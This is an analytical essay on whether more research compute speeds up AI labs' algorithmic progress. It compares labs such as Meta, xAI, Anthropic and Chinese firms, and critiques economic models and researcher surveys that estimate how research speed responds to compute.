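A fairer comparison of research speed would count only the advances each lab made before it could have learned them from rivals. Ho's examples favour the labs with the most compute, since OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer. He concedes that inventing these may not have needed much compute, but thinks it is significant that the labs with the most compute still invented them. DeepSeek's latent attention is probably a counterexample.

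Three examples and one counterexample are too few to estimate how strongly research speed depends on compute. A better test would exclude from each new model's gains those that came from methods a rival had already published or released, or from training on a rival's outputs. Researchers could then compare the rest, which is the lab's own contribution, with its research compute over the same period. R1 would get little credit for the idea of a reasoning model and more for GRPO. For labs that publish their methods, outsiders could do much of this now by checking technical reports against earlier papers, as Barnett did, but they would still need the labs to disclose where their training data came from.

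## Labs with much compute and weaker results

Compute alone doesn't decide how good a lab's methods are, since the labs with the most chips don't always have the most efficient models. Meta and xAI are the best-known examples, and Anthropic has often matched or beaten rivals that had more compute.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute five US labs had in December 2024. The table also shows how much each lab's compute grew over the following year and how its best generally available model scored on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). The scores are from 2 September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

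| Lab | H100e in use, December 2024 (90% interval) | Growth during 2025 | Index score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (DeepMind) | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 3.8× | – |
| OpenAI | 386,000 (276,000–485,000) | 4.5× | 61 |
| Meta | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 4.0× | 61 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 5.7× | 66 |
| xAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 3.0× | 61 |

The estimates for Meta, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to rank the three. OpenAI probably had 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as any of them.

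### Meta: Llama 4 and Muse Spark

In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth. Lockwood's *Llama 4* reports that Behemoth had 2 trillion parameters and that Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens with 32,000 chips. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 13 times its figure for DeepSeek's R1. Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away* reports Meta's claim that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. But Meta postponed the release from April to June and then to "fall or later". *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) reports that engineers had struggled to improve the model substantially. Meta never released it, so outsiders couldn't check the claims.

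Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scores 134 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick (FP8)*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a few days earlier, scores about 145. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, which puts Maverick roughly nine months behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model and Maverick isn't, which probably explains part of the gap.

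Maverick's score alone doesn't show that Meta used compute badly, because Maverick's training run was small. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and was trained on 22 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two thirds of DeepSeek-V3's figure. Behemoth is better evidence of waste, since Meta used over 20 times as much compute on it as on Maverick and got no product from it. Even that compute wasn't entirely wasted, because Meta trained some smaller Llama 4 models alongside Behemoth so that they could learn from it.

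Meta was also late to adopt mixture-of-experts, a published method. Llama 4 was its first model family to use the method (Wolfe, *Llama 4*), and came out eleven months after DeepSeek-V2. The launch damaged Meta's credibility. Llama 4 reached second place on a popular leaderboard, but Artificial Ignorance reports that Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the one it released.

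By May 2025, Meta was considering "significant management changes" in the group responsible for Behemoth, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It then spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. It also hired researchers from rival labs and moved its frontier work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg promised the division "by far the greatest compute per researcher".

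The first result was Muse Spark, released in April 2026. Meta says it spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training methods, including the architecture, the optimiser and the selection of data. It then trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law and compared the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute that Maverick did. Nobody outside Meta can check this figure, which relies on extrapolating from small models. It implies a gain of slightly more than tenfold in a year, close to Epoch AI's best guess for the whole field. According to Fortune (2026), Meta now plans to validate each generation of models before it trains a larger one.

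Later versions came closer to the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) put that model nine points behind the leader in July. Version 1.2 was seven points behind in August and version 1.3 was five behind in September, although the index's scale changed slightly between those two versions.

In July and August, labs with much less compute than Meta matched or beat its models. Muse Spark 1.1 tied with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and in August Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) put Meta's model three points behind Moonshot's Kimi K3. Renting as much compute as Meta's lab had at the end of 2025 would cost about $17 billion a year at $2 per chip-hour, while Zhipu spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025. These figures exaggerate the gap, because Zhipu's spending has presumably grown since then and Meta's total includes chips that serve users. Even so, Meta almost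 certainly had several times as much research compute as Zhipu.

### xAI: large training runs and a late start

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level on the Artificial Analysis index about a week later. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic suggested that its model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI derives 3.4 × 10²⁵, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Grok 3 therefore used about 14 times as much training compute, and at least 4.6 times.

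xAI and Anthropic had almost the same total compute two months earlier, so comparing them gives fairly good evidence that labs with similar compute can differ greatly in efficiency. It is weaker evidence about research speed. xAI was founded in 2023, two years after Anthropic, and came close to the frontier in less than two years. In early 2025 its methods may have been worse than Anthropic's but improving faster, partly because a new lab can copy so much.

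xAI also seems to have used an unusually large share of its budget on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and would have cost about $490 million. That is roughly its estimate for all the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, while SpaceX's filing gives $1.18 billion for all of its AI division's R&D that year, including work on the social network X. The Grok 4 figure depends on vague public statements from xAI, and the company's budget grew in 2025, so xAI's exact share is unknown.

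GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the training compute. But OpenAI had nearly twice as much total compute as xAI at the end of 2024 and almost three times as much a year later. OpenAI used less than xAI on the final training run and more on research. People often cite GPT-5 as evidence that compute matters less than good methods, but its result is also what we should expect if research compute produces better methods.

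xAI improved quickly in 2026. The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3 on the Artificial Analysis index and ranked fourth, at a cost of $0.31 per task. By September, Grok 4.6 had tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI had about 1.1 million H100e available by the middle of the year, up from about 0.6 million in December. SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and the two teams now develop models together. Any of these changes could have contributed.

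SpaceX rents Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. If the deal covers about 300,000 H100e, the price is around $5.70 per chip-hour, well above the roughly $2 that Epoch AI assumed when it estimated Grok 4's training cost. The deal suggests that Anthropic expected to earn more from those chips than xAI did. Better models make extra compute more valuable, particularly for serving customers, so a lab with good methods may buy compute that a less efficient lab is willing to give up. SpaceX may also simply have wanted the revenue.

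### Anthropic against richer rivals

Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. During that period, Anthropic's models consistently did better than OpenAI's at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes, judging from outside the company, that OpenAI considered its huge GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

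By September 2026, Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index by five points. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, which narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Epoch AI put Fable 5.1 three points ahead on software engineering. Anthropic is therefore roughly level with OpenAI overall and ahead in software engineering, the area it has concentrated on.

Training-compute estimates are a poor way to show that Anthropic is efficient. Epoch AI inferred the figures for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely from the models' test scores, using the typical relationship between scores and compute. A lab that does unusually well with little compute will therefore get an estimate that is too high, which hides its advantage. Statements about cost are better evidence. Dario Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and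 that no larger or more expensive model was involved. At the price used earlier, $30 million to $90 million would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was probably smaller in research compute than in total compute, because OpenAI used a larger share of its compute to serve customers. Anthropic could also concentrate its research on fewer products, while OpenAI was developing video models such as Sora. A lab with 60% of a rival's research compute could easily use more than the rival in one field, such as coding. Without a breakdown by project, we can't tell whether Anthropic achieved more with less compute or used more compute than OpenAI on the problems where it did best.

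Anthropic's success has since brought it more compute. Its chip count grew about 5.7-fold in 2025, the fastest growth of the five labs, although Epoch AI used different methods for the two years' counts. Its annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April, OpenAI was still telling investors that it had the advantage in compute. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI cited an analysis suggesting that Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos model because it lacked capacity.

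Recent comparisons are harder to interpret because good models may bring in revenue that buys more chips. Compute and results would then rise together even if extra research compute did not speed up research. The best evidence comes from compute that a lab had before its methods improved.

### ByteDance and Alibaba against smaller Chinese labs

Comparing Chinese labs with each other avoids some of the differences between Chinese and US companies, because the Chinese labs all operate under the same US export controls and hire many of their researchers from the same universities. ByteDance and Alibaba are far larger companies than DeepSeek and Moonshot, but Moonshot had the best Chinese model in October 2026.

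The closest match in time comes from Epoch AI's check of its method for inferring compute from test scores. For each model whose compute it knew, Epoch AI left that model out of the data and predicted its compute from its scores. Dividing the predicted compute by the actual compute gives a rough compute factor.

| Model | Release | True training compute (FLOP) | Predicted from scores | Rough compute factor |
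|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6× |
| Alibaba's Qwen2 | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1× |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9× |

DeepSeek trained V2 on a third of Qwen2's compute and got scores that the method predicts for a larger run than Qwen2's. But the method's predictions are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as 5, so a fourfold difference between two models could be due to chance. Alibaba's factor also improved by about 70% in three months, while its training compute more than doubled. One pair of models from the middle of 2024 isn't enough to determine which lab was improving faster.

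Epoch AI estimates that ByteDance's Doubao Pro used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times the figure for R1. Anson Ho guesses that Doubao Pro was inefficient for its size, though he offers no calculation.

We also don't know whether ByteDance's and Alibaba's AI teams had much more research compute than their smaller rivals. Like Meta, ByteDance uses chips to recommend videos and place advertisements, and Alibaba rents chips to cloud customers. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, so a comparison of open models understates its results. Export controls also affect labs unequally, since some rely more on foreign data centres. The comparison of Chinese labs would be the most informative one if the companies disclosed how much compute their model teams use for research.

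### Scaling, staff and data

OpenAI's models are the best evidence on whether labs with much compute get weaker results because they choose to scale up instead of refining their methods. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so the staff and management were largely the same. Epoch AI argues that new post-training methods gave GPT-5 better results on coding and search than GPT-4.5, with less training compute. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of newer post-training.

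OpenAI didn't apply the new methods at full scale to a model as large as GPT-4.5, probably because that would have taken too much time, data or experimental compute. Testing post-training methods takes more compute on larger models, since the model has to attempt many problems. A lab that puts most of its chips into one very large run may therefore have the largest model but too little compute left to improve it. This could explain some of xAI's inefficiency, though xAI hasn't published enough to confirm it.

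At Meta, the causes are harder to separate because, between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, the company replaced managers, hired leading researchers, rebuilt its training methods and quadrupled its frontier lab's compute. The rapid improvement suggests that a lack of chips didn't cause Llama 4's problems, since Meta already had a cluster of 100,000 H100s and trained Behemoth on only 32,000. The improvement doesn't show how much the new staff contributed, or how much they brought from other labs.

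Poor data may also have contributed. Meta trained Llama 4 partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It removed half of the training examples that were easiest to predict, and an even larger share for Behemoth. We don't know whether this helped or hurt, because Meta hasn't published a comparison. But Meta seems to have concluded that its data was part of the problem. Data selection was one of the three things it rebuilt for Muse Spark, and a second AI unit now works on what an internal memo quoted by Fortune called a "data engine".

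Slow research is only one possible explanation for Llama 4's weak results. DeepSeek had published its mixture-of-experts design and R1's training method before the launch, so Meta could have copied both. Meta was slow to adopt the first and had too little time to make full use of the second, which came out less than three months before Llama 4. A lab can discover methods quickly and still release weak models if its managers choose the wrong methods.

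### Why surprising cases don't measure the effect of compute

These cases establish that compute alone is not enough for fast algorithmic progress. They don't show that extra compute has little effect on research speed, because we can't observe what Meta or xAI would have achieved with fewer chips, and their methods might have been even worse.

The cases also attract attention because they are surprising, and some surprises will occur even if compute matters a great deal. Suppose research speed rises with the square root of compute, so that ten times the compute makes a given lab about three times as fast. Suppose speed also depends on staff, management and data, which vary randomly and by themselves would leave about two thirds of labs within a factor of two of the typical lab's speed. Then a lab with half as much research compute as another will still be faster about 36% of the time, and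 a lab with a tenth as much will be faster about 12% of the time. Among 20 pairs with a tenfold difference, we should expect two or three cases like DeepSeek.

If compute had no effect, the lab with less of it would be faster half the time in both comparisons. To tell whether compute has an effect, researchers would have to choose the pairs of labs before looking at the results and include the unremarkable pairs. They would also have to count unreleased models. Meta's Behemoth has no independent scores, so a dataset of released and tested models leaves it out and makes Meta look more efficient than it was.

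## Estimates of how research speed responds to compute

No one can observe how fast a lab would have progressed with a different amount of compute, so economists have tried to infer the effect from how labs divide their money between chips and staff and from long-run trends in compute and capability. Others have asked researchers how much faster they would work with ten times the compute.

### How easily staff can replace compute

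A lab with few chips can try to compensate with more or better researchers, who might choose experiments more carefully or learn the same things from smaller ones. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and staff. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one holds research back however much a lab has of the other. Epoch AI researchers quoted in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight complement each other in AI research.

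Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to produce one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They start from a version of Jones's model:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency A improves, θ is a general productivity factor, and φ takes the place of 1 − β in the earlier formula, while λ still allows for duplicated work. F combines research compute K and staff L into one measure of research effort:

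F(K, L) = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ is the weight on compute. The table shows what this formula implies for a lab whose compute and staff start out equally important, if its compute changes tenfold and its staff stay the same. It leaves out duplicated work by setting λ to 1.

| σ | Research speed with ten times more compute | Research speed with a tenth of the compute |
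|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 0.46× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 0.28× |
| close to 0 | 1× | 0.1× |

When one lab has ten times the compute of another, the gap in their research speed depends less on σ than on the importance of compute relative to staff, unless σ is close to zero. For σ between 0.83 and 2.58, cutting a lab's compute by nine tenths slows its research by a factor of 2.2 to 3.6. At σ = 1, the same cut slows research by a factor of 1.8 if compute accounts for a quarter of research effort and 5.6 if it accounts for three quarters.

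### Inferring σ from prices

Whitfill and Wu don't observe research speed. They assume instead that each lab buys the cheapest mix of compute and staff that gives it the research effort it wants. At that mix, the last dollar spent on chips adds as much effort as the last dollar spent on salaries, because otherwise the lab could save money by moving spending from one to the other. Combined with the formula for F, this gives

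ln(K / L) = σ · ln(w / r) + constant

where w is the cost of an employee and r is the cost of compute. If pay rises 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by σ per cent. A lab that buys far more compute per employee when chips get cheaper is treating compute and staff as substitutes. A lab that keeps the ratio nearly fixed is treating them as complements.

Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. That makes 25 lab-years, although the main results list 27. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Pay figures come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and from job adverts, salary websites and news reports for the rest. For compute prices, they used rental rates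 for the chips they thought each lab was using.

The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff is σ = 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. If this is right, a lab with a tenth of a competitor's chips could make up much of the difference by hiring more people.

They also estimated σ for the case in which research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, or research compute divided by training compute T. They multiply that number by a constant, which allows for learning from smaller experiments. If a lab can reliably extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the size, for example, it can run a thousand times as many. The equation then becomes

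ln(K / L) = σ · ln(w / r) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

This version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra staff add nothing without more near-frontier experiments, so a lab short of compute couldn't make up for the shortage by hiring.

The two versions differ because, relative to staff pay, the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. Labs bought much more compute per employee as it became much cheaper, which looks like substitution of compute for staff. But frontier-scale experiments became more expensive because frontier models grew so fast, and labs didn't replace those experiments with people.

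Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates on parts of the data and with other measures of prices. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Test | Observations | σ, compute version | σ, frontier-experiments version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
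| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using only pay differences that follow local wages | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar in every test, but the estimates from the compute version differ substantially. Using different compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which moves it from substitutes (above 1) to complements (below 1). With data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49, with a standard error too large to rule out 1. The standard errors may also be too small, because they treat each lab as one independent unit and there are only four labs.

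### Problems with the estimates

The data don't include algorithmic progress. The estimates are based on what labs bought, so they are evidence about research only if labs bought the right mix of chips and staff at market prices. DeepSeek could not do so in 2023 and 2024, because US export controls limited which chips it could buy. Labs without such restrictions may also buy fewer chips than they want because suppliers have run out, and in the estimates the shortage would look like a preference for staff.

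The figures for research compute are the weakest part of this analysis. Whitfill and Wu had no data on it, so they took a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. K is therefore always T/3, and training compute appears on both sides of the frontier-experiments equation. Controlling for T removes it from the left-hand side, which leaves only the relation between headcount and prices. The −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, labs had only about 0.1% more staff when pay was 1% higher relative to the price of compute. Headcount may have responded so little because staff can't replace experiments, or just as easily because labs hired good people as fast as they could find them, whatever the price of chips.

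The assumption also fixes the number of frontier experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every lab could run experiments totaling a third of a frontier training run in each year from 2014 to 2024. The model is supposed to show how labs respond to changes in this number, but the number never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this in a footnote and warn that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio varied a lot over time.

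The assumption that research compute is a third of training compute conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. That estimate makes research compute about nine times training compute. The error would distort both results only if the true ratio changed over time, because the constant in the equation would absorb a fixed error. OpenAI's ratio appears to have changed in 2025, when its main training run shrank. In a paper published three months later, Whitfill and two other co-authors assumed for one of their checks that training takes a tenth of R&D compute.

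The baseline result has a related weakness. It sets K to T/3, so compute per employee is proportional to training compute per employee. The estimate of 2.58 means that this ratio grew much faster than relative prices would explain if σ were 1. But labs had other reasons to train larger models, such as scaling laws that predicted better results and investors willing to fund the training. Whitfill and Wu say that much of the variation in their data comes from firms scaling up training compute over time. If labs would have scaled up even without cheaper chips, the method attributes too much of the growth to chip prices and overstates σ.

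Whitfill and Wu give one argument for preferring the frontier version. Adding training compute to the baseline equation changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if that equation is correct. The argument would be stronger with independent data on research compute. When research compute is calculated from training compute, adding training compute to the equation will change the estimate almost regardless of how research works. The model also predicts that the coefficient on training compute should be 1 − σ. Checking this would be useful, but the published tables give only σ.

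In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. They attributed this both to poor data and to the open question of whether labs need more experimental compute as their training runs grow.

### Compute's share of the research budget

The elasticity of research speed to compute depends on how much compute contributes to research effort, which can be estimated from a lab's spending. If the lab divides its budget efficiently and pays competitive prices, the elasticity of research effort to compute equals compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that this share is between 0.59 and 0.75, and use 0.67.

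This is the elasticity of research effort, and duplication comes on top of it. If doubling both chips and staff doubles research speed (λ = 1), the elasticity of research speed to compute is also 0.67. If doubling both raises speed only 1.4-fold (λ = 0.5), it is about 0.33. Ho and Whitfill couldn't estimate λ separately, but they could estimate its ratio to β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find:

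λ/β = growth of A / (0.67 · growth of compute + 0.33 · growth of staff)

For OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, they estimate annual growth in natural logarithms at 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for A, where 1.1 means about a threefold increase each year. The ratio is about 0.95.

In Jones's model, the gap in algorithmic efficiency between two labs that never learn from each other eventually settles at their compute ratio raised to the power 0.67 · λ/β. For labs with equal staff and a tenfold difference in compute, that gap is about 4.3-fold. If algorithmic efficiency really grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now guesses, λ/β rises to 2 and the gap settles at about 22-fold. The estimated effect of a compute lead therefore depends on the speed of algorithmic progress, which is also disputed in comparisons of models.

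The calculation also counts only OpenAI's own chips and staff, although OpenAI has used ideas from universities and other labs. Ho and Whitfill think these outside inputs probably grew more slowly, in which case the true ratio is higher than their estimate. The growth in A is an average for the whole field, not a measurement of OpenAI's methods. The cost-share rule assumes that labs already know how useful compute is. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, if a lab hasn't found the best mix of inputs, its spending shows only its own belief about compute.

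### The compute-slowdown model

Another approach is based on trends instead of prices. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, November 2025) uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025.

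Their argument has three steps. First, the time horizon depends on effective compute, so

growth of horizon = s · (growth of training compute + growth of A)

where s is the percentage increase in the horizon for each 1% increase in effective compute. Next, they assume that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research. With steady growth, Jones's model then makes A grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Finally, if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate g,

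growth of horizon = s · (1 + λ/β) · g

The horizon therefore grows in proportion to compute, and halving compute growth halves horizon growth. When Whitfill and his co-authors put OpenAI's spending projections into the model, the projected date for AI systems to reach a one-month horizon moved from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years.

They tested one part of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, the models share a recipe but differ in training compute, so the relation between compute and time horizon gives s. A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, explaining about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and test, or 95% after adjusting for how the Llama models split compute between size and data. The estimate of s was about 0.45. This is useful evidence about training larger models with the same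 methods, but it doesn't test whether experimental compute produces better methods.

The trends can't test it either. They provide only two steady growth rates, and anything else that grew steadily over the same years would fit as well, including staff, data budgets and research published by universities. Even if algorithmic progress had run at a fixed rate, regardless of compute, OpenAI's compute and the time horizon would both have followed straight lines on a logarithmic chart.

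The effect of slower compute growth depends on whether better methods also require more compute. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows at about 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.45, the rise in log horizon per unit rise in log effective compute, gives growth in effective compute of about 2.6. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that better methods contributed 1.27 of this, or about 3.5-fold a year, and the rest came from training compute. If better methods depend on compute, halving compute growth halves the growth of the horizon. If they don't, the horizon's growth falls by only about a quarter. Data from 2018 to 2025 can't distinguish between these two cases, because compute growth never slowed.

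In an appendix, they add researchers as a second input and find that halving compute growth would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They appear to have swapped two numbers, giving researchers the 0.67 share that Ho and Whitfill give compute. Correcting this moves the result slightly closer to 50%. The small difference is reassuring about the arithmetic, but the version with researchers still assumes that compute matters for research, which is the question in dispute.

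A sudden change in one lab's compute would be more informative than a trend shared across labs, and US limits on renting compute to Chinese companies may yet cause such a change.

### Asking researchers

People who work on AI can imagine having a different amount of compute and estimate how their research speed would change. Their estimates come in different forms, but most can be converted to an elasticity, the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which research would speed up with ten times the compute.

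The best-known figure comes from AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the document behind the scenario's later stages, states that a survey found researchers would progress at 40% of their normal speed with a tenth of the compute. The polls it describes gave weaker effects. An informal Twitter poll with 185 answers asked how much faster people would work with ten times the compute, and the median was towards the upper end of the band from 1.2 to 2 times. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was 1.18 times faster with ten times the compute, and 0.6 times the normal speed with a tenth of it.

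Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 because they thought the people polled did less compute-intensive work than researchers at the leading labs. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the 0.4 their own judgement. They then extrapolated from it to a thirtyfold cut in compute, which they thought would leave research at about 22% of its normal speed. That implies an elasticity of about 0.45, compared with 0.40 for the tenfold cut.

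Sholto Douglas, then on Google's Gemini team, gave a higher estimate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*. Patel asked how much more effective he would be with ten times the chips, and Douglas thought the Gemini programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute or something like that". Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, but a fivefold speedup from ten times the compute is an elasticity of 0.70.

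The table puts these estimates on one scale. Its last column applies each elasticity to the earlier example of two labs, one with ten times the compute of the other, assuming no leaks between them.

| Source | Answer | Elasticity | Efficiency gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack poll (6 answers), ten times more compute | 1.18× faster | 0.07 | 2× |
| Twitter poll (185 answers), ten times more compute | 1.2× to 2× faster | 0.08 to 0.30 | 2× to 10× |
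| Slack poll, a tenth of the compute | 0.6× the speed | 0.22 | 6× |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, a tenth of the compute | 0.4× the speed | 0.40 | 16× |
| *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* | assumed | 0.5 | 23× |
| Ho and Whitfill, from spending shares, if λ = 1 | – | 0.67 | 37× |
| Douglas, ten times more compute | 5× faster | 0.70 | 40× |

The estimates differ partly because the respondents do different work. Douglas, who worked on pre-training and on making models run efficiently, said most labs had somewhat too few chips for the experiments they wanted to run. In the same interview, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who studied what happens inside models, said his team's big bottleneck was a shortage of talented engineers. Both could be right about their own work, in which case a lab's overall elasticity would depend on its mix of projects.

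The poll respondents were also considering a different question from Douglas. They imagined having more chips for their own work, while he was talking about a whole programme, in which many teams could run experiments at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that giving a company's best team all of the company's compute instead of 20% would make that team only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. That is an elasticity of about 0.25 for one team. A lab that gained five times as much compute could spread it over many teams, so its research should speed up by more than 1.5 times.

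The Slack answers are weak evidence about σ. In them, losing compute slowed research more than gaining compute sped it up, which is what happens when compute and staff are complements. But only six people answered, and their estimates of research speed with a tenth of the compute ranged from 0.2 to 1 times the normal speed.

People have relied on Douglas's remark more than they should on a single off-the-cuff guess. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes it to support the claim that labs are constrained by compute for experiments and not by researchers. The article acknowledges that most of its analysis of AI research rests on the same interview, so the two sources count as one piece of evidence.

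He does AI research himself, and his reasoning is more useful than his number. He pointed out that Google had well over 100,000 employees, many of them talented engineers, and asked why it couldn't put hundreds or thousands more of them on Gemini. He answered that the team lacked compute and the judgement to choose the right experiments, more than engineering work. He also explained why labs can't put all their compute into small experiments. Some changes help small models and hurt large ones, so a lab that never trains at scale may drift towards methods that fail there. This is the strongest argument for the frontier-experiments version of the model.

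Judgement also varies between people. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company's research would go if everyone were as good as its best people instead of its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times. At an elasticity of 0.5, a lab would need 39 times the compute for the same gain, and at 0.70 it would need 14 times. No lab's staff is made up only of its best or its median people, so real differences between labs are smaller. Still, if these answers are roughly right, differences in staff could hide a large effect of compute in any comparison of a few labs.

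Other estimates cover how research speed responds to labour. In March 2024, a survey asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. They estimated that AI progress would be 1.5 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. If 900 times as much labour makes progress five times faster, the elasticity of progress to labour is about 0.24. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that algorithmic progress alone would speed up about twice as much, or tenfold, which gives 0.34. If research has constant returns, compute accounts for the remaining 0.66 to 0.76, in line with the shares Ho and Whitfill guessed from budgets.

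When the five answered more detailed questions about separate causes of the speed-up, such as better debugging and smaller experiments, their answers multiplied to about 14 on average instead of 5. Their estimates depend too much on the wording of the question to determine an elasticity to within a tenth, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The surveys of 2025 and 2026 mostly ask how AI affects research speed, not how compute does. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up more than threefold if AI systems matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Someone who expects compute to limit research should give a lower probability, but so should someone who doubts that the tasks represent real research. Cunningham and colleagues cite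 newer surveys in which technical workers report that AI tools make them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of about 4 times from Anthropic. These answers describe the value of AI help at a lab's current level of compute, so they don't show how research speed would change with more or less compute.

### Doubled budgets and randomised trials

Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both.

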